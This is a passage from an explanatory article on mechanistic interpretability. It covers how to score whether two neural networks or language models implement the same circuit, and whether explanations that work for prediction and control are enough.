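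They tested this on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 for pairs with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 for pairs that matched a sorting network with a counting one. On the task of choosing the right name, the average score was 0.73 among GPT-2 models, 0.92 among Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

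If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. But they have to know which components don't matter before they can make the variants. For language models, Sun and Toneva took that information from published circuits, so mistakes in those circuits could affect the score.

### Whether prediction and control are enough

A pragmatist can reply that an explanation doesn't have to be the only one. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view and compare it with physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics use different terms but make the same predictions. If two explanations of a network agree on every input and intervention that anyone cares about, choosing between them may have no practical value. Google DeepMind's turn to pragmatic interpretability reflects a related view.

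It is hard to know in advance which inputs and interventions will matter. Joshi and colleagues use the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If changing some activations makes the model refuse more often, that result supports using the change under the conditions tested, but it doesn't show that those activations are the refusal mechanism or that the change will work against a new kind of jailbreak. So even someone who only wants to predict and control the model has to test competing explanations, at least where they predict different results.

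In the network with two copies of its input, the circuit containing only A predicts every output correctly when nobody intervenes. But if an engineer relies on that circuit and deletes A to stop the behaviour, nothing changes, because B still produces it.
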